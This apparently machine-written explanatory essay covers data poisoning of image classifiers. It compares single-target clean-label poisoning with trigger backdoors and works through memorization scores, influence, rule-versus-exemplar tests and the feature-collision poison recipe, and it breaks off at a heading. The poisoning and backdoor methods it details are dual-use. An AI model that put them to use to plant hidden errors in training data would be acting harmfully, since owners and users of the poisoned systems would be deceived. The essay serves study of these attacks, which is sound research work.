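# Single-Target Data Poisoning and Trigger Backdoors: Memorized Exception or Learned Rule?

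## Two ways to plant an error through training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of a machine-learning system's training examples or adds new ones, and the system's owner unknowingly trains on the result. Attackers have many opportunities to do this because many training sets are too large for anyone to inspect. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites Open Images, with about 9 million pictures, and Amazon Products, with about 233 million entries. Both were scraped from the web, in many cases from unknown sources.

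Early data poisoning attacks tried to make the whole system unusable. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these availability attacks and notes that owners can usually detect them because overall accuracy falls. Two subtler attacks leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Instance poisoning changes the prediction on one test input that the attacker chose in advance. A trigger backdoor changes the prediction on any input that contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Instance poisoning is often described as planting a memorized exception, and a trigger backdoor as planting a learned rule.

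### How a classifier learns

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, an airport scanner might sort X-ray images of luggage into "safe" and "dangerous". Its developers start from a training set of many images, each paired with a label that names the right class. The classifier is a neural network, a calculation arranged in layers with many adjustable values called parameters. It takes an image's pixels as input, computes a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability.

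Training sets the network's parameters by reducing a loss function, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and large when it doesn't. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. This changes θ to θ − α∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the average loss over a handful of examples and α for the step size. The program repeats this with the next handful and goes through the whole training set many times.

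An attacker who supplies training examples partly determines how the parameters are updated. Instance poisoning works because the same parameters process every image, so a training step that improves the fit on one image also shifts the predictions on others, including images outside the training set.

The layers before the network's final layer together turn an image into a list of numbers, and the space of such lists is called the feature space. In InceptionV3, an image network that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the list has 2,048 entries. Two images may differ a great deal in their pixels and still lie close together in feature space. The final layer only draws flat boundaries through that space and assigns a class to each side.

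Developers can train a network from scratch, fitting all its layers from random starting values. Or they can take a network that someone else has trained, freeze everything up to the feature space, and fit only a new final layer to their own data. Retraining only the last layer takes little compute, but it also helps the attacker. Because the earlier layers are frozen, an attacker who has a copy of them can calculate in advance where every image will lie in feature space, and only the boundary can move. When the network is trained from scratch, the poisoned data also influence the feature space as it forms.

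Schwarzschild and colleagues tested feature collision, an attack that places altered training images next to the chosen test image in feature space. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 22% of trials when only the last layer was trained and in about 1% when the whole network was trained from scratch. Part of that drop arises because the from-scratch figure averages over three network designs, and the attacker had access to only one of them.

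### One bag, or any bag with a sticker

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates instance poisoning with a luggage scanner. An attacker wants one particular bag to pass. The image of that bag is the target, and "safe" is the adversarial label, the wrong class that the attacker wants the network to predict. Before training, the attacker makes small changes to a few training images. Human reviewers inspect the data and find nothing wrong. The trained scanner performs as expected on a validation set, labelled images that the developers kept out of training, but it passes the attacker's bag.

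The attacker never alters the target, so the attack can be used where altering it is impossible. Shafahi and colleagues imagine a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email, which the retailer can't edit. But the attacker must know the exact target in advance. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image left to right, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% in the original set-up to 7%. A real bag can land on the belt at any angle, so an attack aimed at one particular bag may in practice work only on one particular picture of it.

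In the sticker version, the attacker adds the image of a sticker to some of the training images and, in the simplest form of the attack, labels them all "safe". The attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which bag to smuggle and can put the sticker on any bag months later, but somebody does have to put it there. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out the equivalent attack on a traffic-sign detector. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, their poisoned network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

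Let f(x; θ) be the class that a network with parameters θ predicts for input x, and let θ<sub>p</sub> be the parameters after training on poisoned data. Instance poisoning succeeds if f(x<sub>t</sub>; θ<sub>p</sub>) equals the adversarial label for the single target x<sub>t</sub>. Let T(x) be x with the trigger added. A trigger backdoor succeeds to the extent that f(T(x); θ<sub>p</sub>) equals the adversarial label across inputs x in general. In both cases the attacker also wants every other prediction to stay the same.

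*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) separates attacks that need access only to the training data from those that also need access to the test input. Geiping and colleagues see a trade-off in which the trigger attacker needs more access but does not have to choose a target in advance.

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the network on the customer's behalf and may change any part of the process, not just the data. For some of their networks, they did adjust the training settings. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their attacker knew neither the network's design nor the rest of the training set, which held about 600,000 face images, and planted a working trigger by adding around 50 images.

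### Poisons, labels and the budget

A poison is a training example that the attacker has altered or added. If the attacker controls the labels, instance poisoning is almost trivial, because the attacker can add the image of the bag to the training set with the label "safe" and wait for the network to fit it. According to NIST, this is why researchers mostly study instance poisoning in the clean-label setting, where each poison has the label that a human would give it.

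A clean-label attacker on the scanner would start with images of harmless bags, correctly labelled "safe", and alter their pixels so slightly that no reviewer would object. Researchers usually cap the change to each pixel, often at 8 or 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Some attacks are called clean-label even though they can alter images visibly. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the original form of feature collision, which had no such cap, could make a photograph of a cat unrecognizable.

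Both instance poisoning and trigger backdoors can use clean labels. The first trigger backdoors used mislabelled images. Clean-label versions came later and, according to NIST, typically need more poisoned examples to work. Comparing a clean-label instance attack with a false-label trigger attack therefore changes both the attack type and the labelling, and any difference between the resulting networks could come from either.

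The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1% as a typical value, which is 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. Other published budgets vary by several orders of magnitude. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet, or over a thousand of its million-plus photographs. Gu and colleagues reported success on handwritten digits when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set. The 50 faces Chen and colleagues used were less than 0.01% of their training set.

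Percentages like these are an unreliable basis for comparison. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the budget at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend across attacks. Papers should report the absolute number of poisons alongside the percentage.

### Two percentages with one name

Papers on both attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the network predicts the adversarial label, but they define an attempt differently.

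In instance poisoning, each attempt is a complete attack, in which the researcher picks a target, makes the poisons, trains a network on them and checks its prediction for that target. Shafahi and colleagues succeeded in all 1,099 attempts on a network that told dogs from fish. Each attempt used a new target and retrained only the last layer. Geiping and colleagues drew ten combinations of target and poisons, trained eight new networks on each, and averaged the eighty outcomes.

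A researcher can measure a trigger backdoor's success rate with just one trained network, by adding the trigger to many test images and calculating the percentage that the network assigns to the adversarial label. Gu and colleagues got above 99% this way on handwritten digits and above 90% on stop signs. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard test suite for backdoors, uses the same kind of measure. *BITE* (2022), which presents a backdoor attack on text classifiers, excludes test inputs that already belong to the adversarial class, since those would count as successes without any attack.

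Suppose both attacks on the scanner have a reported success rate of 90%. For instance poisoning, this means that if ten smugglers each poisoned a separate scanner to get their own bag through, about nine would succeed. For the trigger backdoor, it means that one smuggler with one poisoned scanner could get about 90 of every 100 stickered bags through. The instance-poisoning rate doesn't measure whether a second bag would get through, and a backdoor rate from a single network doesn't measure whether the attack would work again on a newly trained scanner.

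Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. Xu and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes and attacked each nine times, once for every wrong class, training eight networks per attack. The mean success rate over the 900 attacks was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked on all eight networks, while 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time. Success therefore depends heavily on which image the attacker wants misclassified and which class it should be mistaken for. Xu and colleagues left backdoors out of their study because, in their view, the difficulty of a backdoor depends largely on the choice of trigger and not on the properties of the individual test image.

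Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that scores the two attacks in the same way. Every trial has one target image, and most of the reported rates are averages over 100 trials. Rates within the benchmark can be compared with each other, but not with the 99% in *BadNets*.

### An exception or a rule

Both attacks use a small part of the training set to teach the network an exception, a departure from what it would have done after training on clean data. The claim under examination is that the two exceptions differ in form. Under this claim, instance poisoning makes the network store a single fact, that this bag is safe, which conflicts with everything else it has learned about bags, while a trigger backdoor teaches it a general rule, that a sticker means safe.

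Much of the literature leans towards this view. NIST writes that a backdoored classifier learns to associate the trigger with the adversarial class. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes a strong correlation between the trigger and the class. It adds that attacks built for specific test inputs should not be expected to carry over to other inputs, even within the same class. But this only describes how many inputs an attack affects. A network could make an error on one input for several reasons, and having stored that input is only one of them.

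In clean-label instance poisoning, the target is not in the training set under any label. The scanner never trains on the smuggler's bag, so it cannot have memorized that bag in the way it might memorize a mislabelled training image. Its error on the bag comes from training on slightly altered, correctly labelled images of other bags.

Researchers also use overlapping terms for the two attacks. Geiping and colleagues describe their single-target attack as "a backdoor that is only triggered for a specific image", and Shafahi and colleagues write of the unaltered target gaining a "backdoor" into the wrong class. *Securing AI Systems (2025)*, a guide to known attacks, classifies backdoors as a specialized subset of targeted poisoning. Schwarzschild and colleagues say the main difference between the attacks is whether the attacker needs access at test time. They call the difference between one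 target and many "not essential", because an attacker could also aim a triggerless attack at a collection of images.

In 2017, Chen and colleagues had already described two kinds of backdoor, one of which is close to single-target poisoning. The first kind is triggered by a pattern, such as a pair of glasses that anyone can put on. The second is triggered only by a single input and others that closely resemble it, and it took just five poisoned training examples to plant.

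## What it means to memorize an exception and what it means to learn a rule

Researchers cannot tell a stored fact from a learned rule just by counting the affected inputs. Machine-learning theory defines memorization in a way researchers can measure, and psychologists have experiments that distinguish applying a rule from comparing new cases with remembered examples.

### Memorization and influence

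Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorization by comparing networks trained with and without one example. Take a training set S that contains an image x<sub>i</sub> with the label y<sub>i</sub>. Train many networks on S, and many others on S without that example. The memorization score is the share of the first group that predicts y<sub>i</sub> for x<sub>i</sub>, minus the share of the second group that does:

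mem(A, S, i) = Pr<sub>h∼A(S)</sub>[h(x<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub>] − Pr<sub>h∼A(S∖i)</sub>[h(x<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub>]

Here A is the training algorithm, h is a network it produces, and S∖i is the training set without example i. The formula uses probabilities because training starts from random values, so two runs on the same data give different networks. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score is above a fixed value, such as 0.5.

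His explanation of why networks memorize starts from rare kinds of input. A large training set contains many kinds of object that appear only once. A training algorithm can't tell from a single example whether it is a rare but genuine case or a labelling mistake, so an algorithm that does well on rare cases will fit some mistakes too. When a mislabelled example belongs to a common kind, the other examples point to the correct label, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and can lower accuracy.

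Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured the same difference for pairs of examples. The influence of training example i on an image x with label y is

infl(A, S, i, (x, y)) = Pr<sub>h∼A(S)</sub>[h(x) = y] − Pr<sub>h∼A(S∖i)</sub>[h(x) = y]

The image x can come from outside the training set. If x and y are the training example itself, the formula reduces to the memorization score, which is why researchers also call memorization self-influence. In instance poisoning, x is the target and y is the adversarial label, so a poison's influence is how much its presence raises the attack's chance of success. The target of a clean-label attack has no memorization score, so researchers can measure only the poisons' influence on it.

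Computing these scores directly would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks that had seen a given example with those that hadn't. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. They also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the chance of a correct prediction on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of the 1,462 test images in these pairs, only one training image had an effect this large.

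Most of the paired images looked alike, and the pairs with the highest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang removed the memorized training images in such pairs and retrained. Accuracy on the matching test images fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points, and nearly all of that loss came from the matching images. A memorized example can change predictions outside the training set, but mostly on a few inputs that resemble it.

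### The reference case: a mislabelled target

The clearest case of a memorized exception is the attack in which the smuggler adds the scan of his own bag to the training set, labelled "safe". Suppose that 97 of 100 scanners trained with this scan pass the bag, while 3 of 100 trained without it do. The memorization score is then 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. For an ordinary harmless bag, correctly labelled, the shares might be 0.99 and 0.98, a score of 0.01, because even a scanner trained without that bag's scan learns from thousands of similar ones that such bags are safe.

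A low score can also mean that the network never fitted the label. If the scanner's developers use settings that discourage memorization, perhaps only 10 of 100 scanners pass the smuggler's bag even when its scan is in the training set. The score is then 0.07, and the attack has failed.

Another problem is that copies can hide memorization. Suppose the smuggler adds the same scan twice. Removing one copy leaves the other, so the share of scanners that pass the bag might fall only from 0.97 to 0.96. Each copy then scores 0.01, although the scanner has memorized the bag as thoroughly as before. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, raise this objection to measuring influence by removing one example at a time. Removing both copies brings the difference back to 0.94.

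The same applies to poisons that resemble each other. The influence of the whole group shows only that the attack worked. To find out whether the attack depended on particular poisons, a researcher has to remove them one at a time or in small sets.

### How one training step changes another prediction

Influence scores compare fully trained networks, but a single training step shows more clearly how training on one image changes the prediction on another.

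Let z be a training example, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss on it when the network has parameters θ. A gradient step of size α on z changes the parameters to θ′ = θ − α∇ℓ(z; θ). Now take another input x and compute its loss for whichever label is of interest. If the step is small, the change in that loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

ℓ(x; θ′) − ℓ(x; θ) ≈ ∇ℓ(x; θ) · (θ′ − θ)

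Substituting −α∇ℓ(z; θ) for θ′ − θ gives

ℓ(x; θ′) − ℓ(x; θ) ≈ −α ∇ℓ(x; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. In a network with two parameters, gradients of (1, 3) and (2, 1) have an inner product of 5. With a step size of 0.01, the step on z lowers the loss on x by about 0.05. If the inner product is negative, the loss on x rises instead. To make the target receive the adversarial label, an attacker therefore needs poisons whose gradients point in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the target's loss for that label.

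Pruthi and colleagues estimate the influence of z over a whole training run by adding up this quantity over all the steps that use z. They tested the approximation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by comparing predicted and actual changes in the loss on 100 test images, and found a correlation of 0.978.

The derivation assumes training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls unrealistic. For a batch of b examples, Pruthi and colleagues assign each example 1/b of the step, but other training methods need a different formula. The gradients also change during training, so two images that affect each other strongly early on may not do so later. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) describes this as a change in which examples the network treats as similar.

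If x and z are the same example, the inner product is the squared length of its gradient, which is never negative. A small step on an example therefore lowers its own loss, and lowers it more when the gradient is long. Mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients. Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled 10% of CIFAR-10's training images and ranked all the images by estimated self-influence. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images.

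The formula becomes simpler when only the last layer is trained. Let h<sub>x</sub> and h<sub>z</sub> be the feature vectors of the two images, their coordinates in feature space. The last layer multiplies a feature vector by a matrix of weights to get a score for each class, and then turns the scores into probabilities p. Let e be a list with 1 at the label of interest and 0 everywhere else, so that p − e is the network's error on the image. The gradient for the weight matrix is this error multiplied by the feature vector, and the change in the loss becomes

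ℓ(x; θ′) − ℓ(x; θ) ≈ −α [(p<sub>x</sub> − e<sub>x</sub>) · (p<sub>z</sub> − e<sub>z</sub>)] (h<sub>x</sub> · h<sub>z</sub>)

Suppose the scanner gives the smuggler's bag a 10% probability of being safe, and gives a harmless training bag, correctly labelled "safe", 80%. If we use "safe" as the label for both, the errors are (−0.9, 0.9) and (−0.2, 0.2), and their inner product is 0.36. If the inner product of the features is 5 and the step size is 0.1, one training step on the harmless bag lowers the smuggler's loss for the label "safe" by about 0.18. If the scanner already gave the harmless bag 99%, the loss would fall by only a twentieth as much. A correctly labelled image can therefore push another image towards the wrong class if their features are similar and the network's error on the correctly labelled image is not already close to zero.

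This also happens in ordinary training. In an example from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), one training step on a handwritten "4" changes the network's prediction for a "9" more than its prediction for a "0", and makes the network more likely to classify the "9" as a "4".

When all the layers are trained, the total includes the feature term plus terms from the parameters of every earlier layer. Those earlier layers matter a great deal for memorization. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-100, they found 38 training images with memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. They had trained the frozen layers on the full training set, including the images they later left out, and those layers already placed the memorized images close to others of their class. Leaving an image out of only the last layer's training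 can therefore hide that the network has memorized it.

### Rules and exemplars

The influence score and the gradient formula don't show which features of an image decide its label. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) tested this with a method from cognitive psychology. A rule-based learner labels a new item using the fewest features that separate the classes. An exemplar-based learner labels it by its overall similarity to examples it has seen, using many or all of the features.

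In one illustration, objects differ in colour and shape. Green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner sees some of the combinations and then has to name a green circle, which it has never seen.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner's answer | Exemplar-based learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | undecided | undecided |
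| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner finds easier to pick up. Dasgupta and colleagues call this preference feature-level bias. People tend to go by shape and answer "fep".

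Partial exposure separates the two kinds of learner. Both a diamond and a circle are now "fep", so shape can't determine the label, and a rule-based learner goes by colour. The added purple diamond doesn't help an exemplar-based learner, because it shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle. The green circle still shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep.

Dasgupta and colleagues measure exemplar bias by subtracting accuracy under partial exposure from accuracy in the zero-shot condition, where rule-based and exemplar-based learners should both answer correctly. A difference of zero indicates a rule-based learner. In tests on points in a plane, a simple linear classifier scored zero, a similarity-based method scored high, and neural networks scored in between.

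They then trained a small text network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. It labelled 84% of the test reviews correctly in the zero-shot condition and 30% under partial exposure. In the cue-conflict condition it got 20% right, so it learned the word more readily than the sentiment. On photographs of faces, partial exposure never did significantly better than zero shot. For one pair of features, accuracy on blond men was about 75% when the researchers discarded the photographs of blond people who weren't men, and about 60% when they kept them.

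Partial exposure also creates a correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label, but that correlation alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. When Dasgupta and colleagues built other training sets with the same correlation but different mixtures of features, the drop largely disappeared. They concluded that standard neural networks are largely exemplar-based and favour some features over others.

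That conclusion does not hold for every network. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues ran the partial-exposure test on transformers, the type of network behind most language models (*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, 2022). Small transformers generalized entirely by rule when they learned artificial two-feature items through training, but entirely by similarity when they received the labelled examples as part of their input. Data poisoning acts through training, so the rule-based result is the relevant one here, though the items were far simpler than photographs.

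Psychologists have studied this distinction for decades. In Medin and Schaffer's context model (1978), people classify a new item by comparing it with stored examples, giving some features more weight than others. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) uses this model for comparison. Other theories propose that people learn a boundary between categories, or a rule that they can put into words. In *How do we generalize?* (2021), Taylor, Cortese and colleagues set out to decide whether people generalize from separately stored memories or from merged, general ones. They largely agreed that both probably play a part, and they warn against inferring a mechanism from behaviour alone.

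### Four tests for a learned exception

These definitions lead to four tests that apply to any exception planted by poisoning. Each test uses a mislabelled target as the reference case for a memorized exception and an ideal sticker rule as the reference case for a learned rule.

The unseen-input test checks whether the exception holds on inputs that were not in the training data. After training on one mislabelled bag, a scanner should pass that bag and perhaps other scans of it, but no unrelated dangerous bags. If it has learned the sticker rule, it should pass new bags that carry the sticker.

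A researcher can test whether a model has memorized exceptions or learned a rule by counting how many more poisons the attacker needs for each additional input. With memorized exceptions, the attacker needs ten mislabelled scans for ten unrelated bags, one for each. If the model can instead learn a rule from fifty stickered images, the attacker needs no further poisons for the next thousand stickered bags.

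The dependence test is whether the exception relies on particular training examples, and researchers can measure this with influence scores. Removing the only mislabelled scan of the smuggler's bag restores the correct prediction, but removing one of fifty stickered images should make little difference because the model can learn the same thing from the other forty-nine.

The new-combination test adapts partial exposure to poisoning. Suppose the training set contains stickered suitcases labelled "safe", along with suitcases and guitar cases that have no stickers and are correctly labelled "dangerous". The researcher then puts the sticker on a dangerous guitar case. A rule-based scanner passes it because of the sticker. An exemplar-based scanner doesn't clearly favour either label, because the case shares its sticker with the "safe" suitcases and its type with the "dangerous" guitar cases.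 A mislabelled target has no separate feature to move to another bag, so the researcher must find a candidate feature before using this test.

### Why the tests can disagree

The four tests measure different things, and an exception can look like a rule on one and a stored fact on another. In Feldman and Zhang's image pairs, for example, the training images meet the definition of memorization, yet they change predictions on images the network never saw. A behavior that holds on unseen inputs is therefore weak evidence for a rule when those inputs closely resemble a poison. An exemplar-based scanner could let through thousands of new stickered suitcases without storing more examples and still stop the stickered guitar case.

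The number of poisons can distort the dependence test in both directions. If the training data contains two copies of a mislabelled scan, each copy looks unimportant, even though the scanner has stored a single fact. An attacker who uses as few stickered images as possible may need every one of them, even if together they teach a rule.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of their features. If so, a network could memorize the few images that contain a sticker and still recognize the sticker on a guitar case.

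Some of the disagreement may arise because "exception" and "rule" are two ends of a scale. Dasgupta and colleagues cite the psychologist Pothos for the view that learners differ in how many features they use. A scanner that passes any stickered bag uses one feature, one that passes only stickered suitcases uses a few, and one that passes a single bag may depend on nearly everything in the picture.

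Training examples also fall along a scale. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, scored examples by how often networks predict their labels correctly without having trained on them. Mislabelled and out-of-place examples were at one end and highly regular ones at the other. A single task can also mix regular and arbitrary answers. *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024) uses an adjustable noise setting that runs from 0, where a general rule fixes every answer, to 1, where every answer is arbitrary and the network has to learn each one separately.

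Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, question whether the two kinds of knowledge are separable in a neural network. They point to a 1986 network that learned English past tenses, in which the same weights held both the regular pattern and knowledge of individual verbs. They also simulated learners that stored each verb's statistics separately and shared nothing between verbs. In 85% of runs, one of these learners appeared to learn differences between verb classes before differences between individual verbs, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of abstract learning.

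## Feature collision: how one poisoned image changes the prediction on another

In a feature collision attack, the attacker can change the prediction on a target image without adding that image to the training set. Shafahi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a network that classifies images as dogs or fish. They altered a picture of a dog until its feature vector almost matched that of a chosen fish picture, and added it to the training set with its correct label, "dog". After they retrained the last layer, the network classified the fish as a dog.

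### Making the poison

The attacker starts from a base image, an ordinary picture from the adversarial class, such as a harmless bag. Let x<sub>b</sub> be the base image, x<sub>t</sub> the target and h(x) the feature vector of an image x. The poison x<sub>p</sub> is the image that minimizes a sum of two terms:

x<sub>p</sub> = argmin<sub>x</sub> ‖h(x) − h(x<sub>t</sub>)‖² + β‖x − x<sub>b</sub>‖²

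The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space. The second is the squared distance between the poison and the base in pixels, which keeps the poison looking like a harmless bag so a reviewer will label it "safe". The number β sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too high, the poison stays far from the target in feature space, and if it is too low, the changes become visible.

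The attacker starts with x = x<sub>b</sub> and alternates between two steps:

Forward step: x̂ = x − λ∇<sub>x</sub>‖h(x) − h(x<sub>t</sub>)‖²

Backward step: x ← (x̂ + λβx<sub>b</sub>) / (1 + λβ)

The forward step uses gradient descent with step size λ to change the image's pixels without changing the network's parameters. The backward step takes a weighted average of the result and the base image. If λβ is 0.25 and the forward step has raised a pixel from its base value of 120 to 130, the backward step changes it to (130 + 0.25 × 120) / 1.25 = 128.

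To compute the gradient, the attacker needs a copy of the layers that produce the features. Goldblum and colleagues consider this requirement realistic because most developers who retrain only part of a network start from a standard public one.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose the scanner's frozen layers reduce each bag to two numbers, called features. The first separates ordinary harmless bags from ordinary dangerous ones, and the second is zero for nearly every bag. With two classes, the last layer needs only one weight per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts "safe" if the score is positive. We can approximate training by choosing the smallest weights that give every "safe" training bag a score of at least 1 and every "dangerous" one a score of at most −1.

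The clean training set contains a harmless bag at (2, 0) and a dangerous bag at (−2, 0), so the weights are (0.5, 0). The smuggler's bag, at (−1, 2), scores −0.5, so the scanner stops it. The attacker then adds one poison, a harmless bag whose altered image has the features (−1, 2.5). With the old weights it would also score −0.5, but its label is "safe", so training has to raise its score to 1. The two ordinary bags prevent the first weight from falling, so the second weight rises from 0 to 0.6.

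| Bag | Features | Label in training | Score with weights (0.5, 0) | Score with weights (0.5, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless bag | (2, 0) | safe | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary dangerous bag | (−2, 0) | dangerous | −1 | −1 |
| Poison | (−1, 2.5) | safe (second training run only) | −0.5 | 1 |
| Smuggler's bag | (−1, 2) | never in training | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The boundary turns by about 50 degrees, but the ordinary bags keep their scores because their second feature is zero. The smuggler's bag now passes, although no training step used it. Its score rose because training increased a weight to fit the poison, and that weight also applies to the smuggler's bag.

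*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the attack must succeed if the network fits the poison and the target is closer to the poison than the poison is to the boundary, because the target is then on the poison's side. Here the target is 0.5 from the poison, and the poison is about 1.28 from the boundary.

By Feldman's definition, the scanner has memorized the poison. It labels the poison safe if the poison was in its training data and dangerous otherwise, so the poison's memorization score is 1. The poison's influence on the smuggler's bag is also 1. The memorized label is correct, since the poison is a picture of a harmless bag, but learning that label has the side effect of making the scanner mislabel the smuggler's bag.

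### One poison against 1,099 targets

In the dog-and-fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues trained the last layer of InceptionV3 on 900 pictures of each animal plus one poisoned image. They altered the poison for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if it came within 3 units of the target in feature space. They took that threshold from the smallest distance between any two training images. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. Koh and Liang's earlier method had succeeded in 57% of attempts on the same task. The success rate was still 100% when Shafahi and colleagues limited the change to 2 steps per pixel.

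Accuracy on the other test images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and never by more than 0.4. The boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees, mostly during the first pass through the data. A turn of that size probably lowers accuracy so little for the same reason as in the worked example: the feature space has 2,048 dimensions, and the boundary can turn in directions along which ordinary dogs and fish hardly differ.

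The number of dimensions also explains why the network could always fit the poison. Requiring the last layer to give each training image a particular score sets up one equation per image, with the weights as the unknowns. With 1,801 images and 2,048 weights, there were more unknowns than equations, so the system had infinitely many exact solutions unless some equations contradicted each other, as they would if the same picture appeared under two labels. The last layer could therefore fit the poison and still fit the other 1,800 images. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible on such tasks, and they attribute theirs to this surplus of weights. When they added 900 cat images as a third class, the number of weights tripled, and all 100 attacks succeeded.

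Spare weights are not enough for a successful attack, however. A last layer with room to fit every poison will still classify the target correctly if the poisons' features don't end up close enough to the target's. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision succeeded in only 22% of trials, even though the last layer had 5,120 weights for 2,500 training images. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps, and the network's frozen layers had been trained on different pictures. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested feature collision with 500 poisons on the full CIFAR-10 training set. It succeeded in 15% of trials with a limit of 8 steps per pixel and in 35% with a limit of 22.

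### When every layer can change

If the developers retrain the whole network, the poison's position in feature space can change. Shafahi and colleagues took a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, altered a picture of a frog so that it overlapped with an airplane in feature space, and continued training all the layers with this one poison in the data. Retraining moved the poison back among the frogs, while the airplane stayed with the other airplanes and the boundary did not move.

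The collision had depended on flaws in the early layers, which gave two very different pictures nearly the same features. Because the poison carried its correct label, training reduced its loss by repairing those flaws. Shafahi and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a network on slightly altered, correctly labelled images to make it harder to fool. The network fitted the poison here too, but its prediction on the target did not change. Memorizing a poison therefore isn't enough to change the prediction on a target. The network must also be unable to tell the two apart, or able to fit the poison without doing so.

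To make them harder to separate, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before running the two-step procedure:

x<sub>b</sub> ← γx<sub>t</sub> + (1 − γ)x<sub>b</sub>

With γ = 0.3, the target contributes 30% of every pixel value in the poison image. The attack also used about 50 poisons made from different base images, so that the network would have to find features that distinguish the target from all of them at once. Over 30 trials, attacks with 50 poisons got a bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time. Attacks to get an airplane classified as a frog succeeded 53% of the time, and more often for unusual airplanes. In the bird attacks, the success rate rose with the number of poisons and fell when the copy of the target was fainter.

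The boundary again moved by only a fraction of a degree. Instead, the early layers changed so that the target's feature vector moved with the poisons across the boundary into the other class. When only the last layer is trained, the target's feature vector stays fixed and the boundary moves past it.

Shafahi and colleagues also removed one component at a time from a successful attack on a single airplane image. The attack failed without the blended copy, without the feature-space optimization, and when all 50 poisons came from the same base image. Poisons made from a single frog image seem to have acted as adversarial training, teaching the network to recognize that frog however it was altered.

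The blending complicates the claim that the network never trains on the target. The target itself is still absent from the training set, but 50 images now contain a faint copy of it under the adversarial label. This attack is therefore closer than the one-poison attack to adding the mislabelled target to the training set.

These results also depend on the training method. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a 92% success rate in the original set-up, with 50 poisons and a similar small network. The rate fell to 51% when they used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and randomly flipped and cropped the images. All of these attacks started from a trained network, and feature collision almost never works on a network trained from scratch.

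### Surrounding the target

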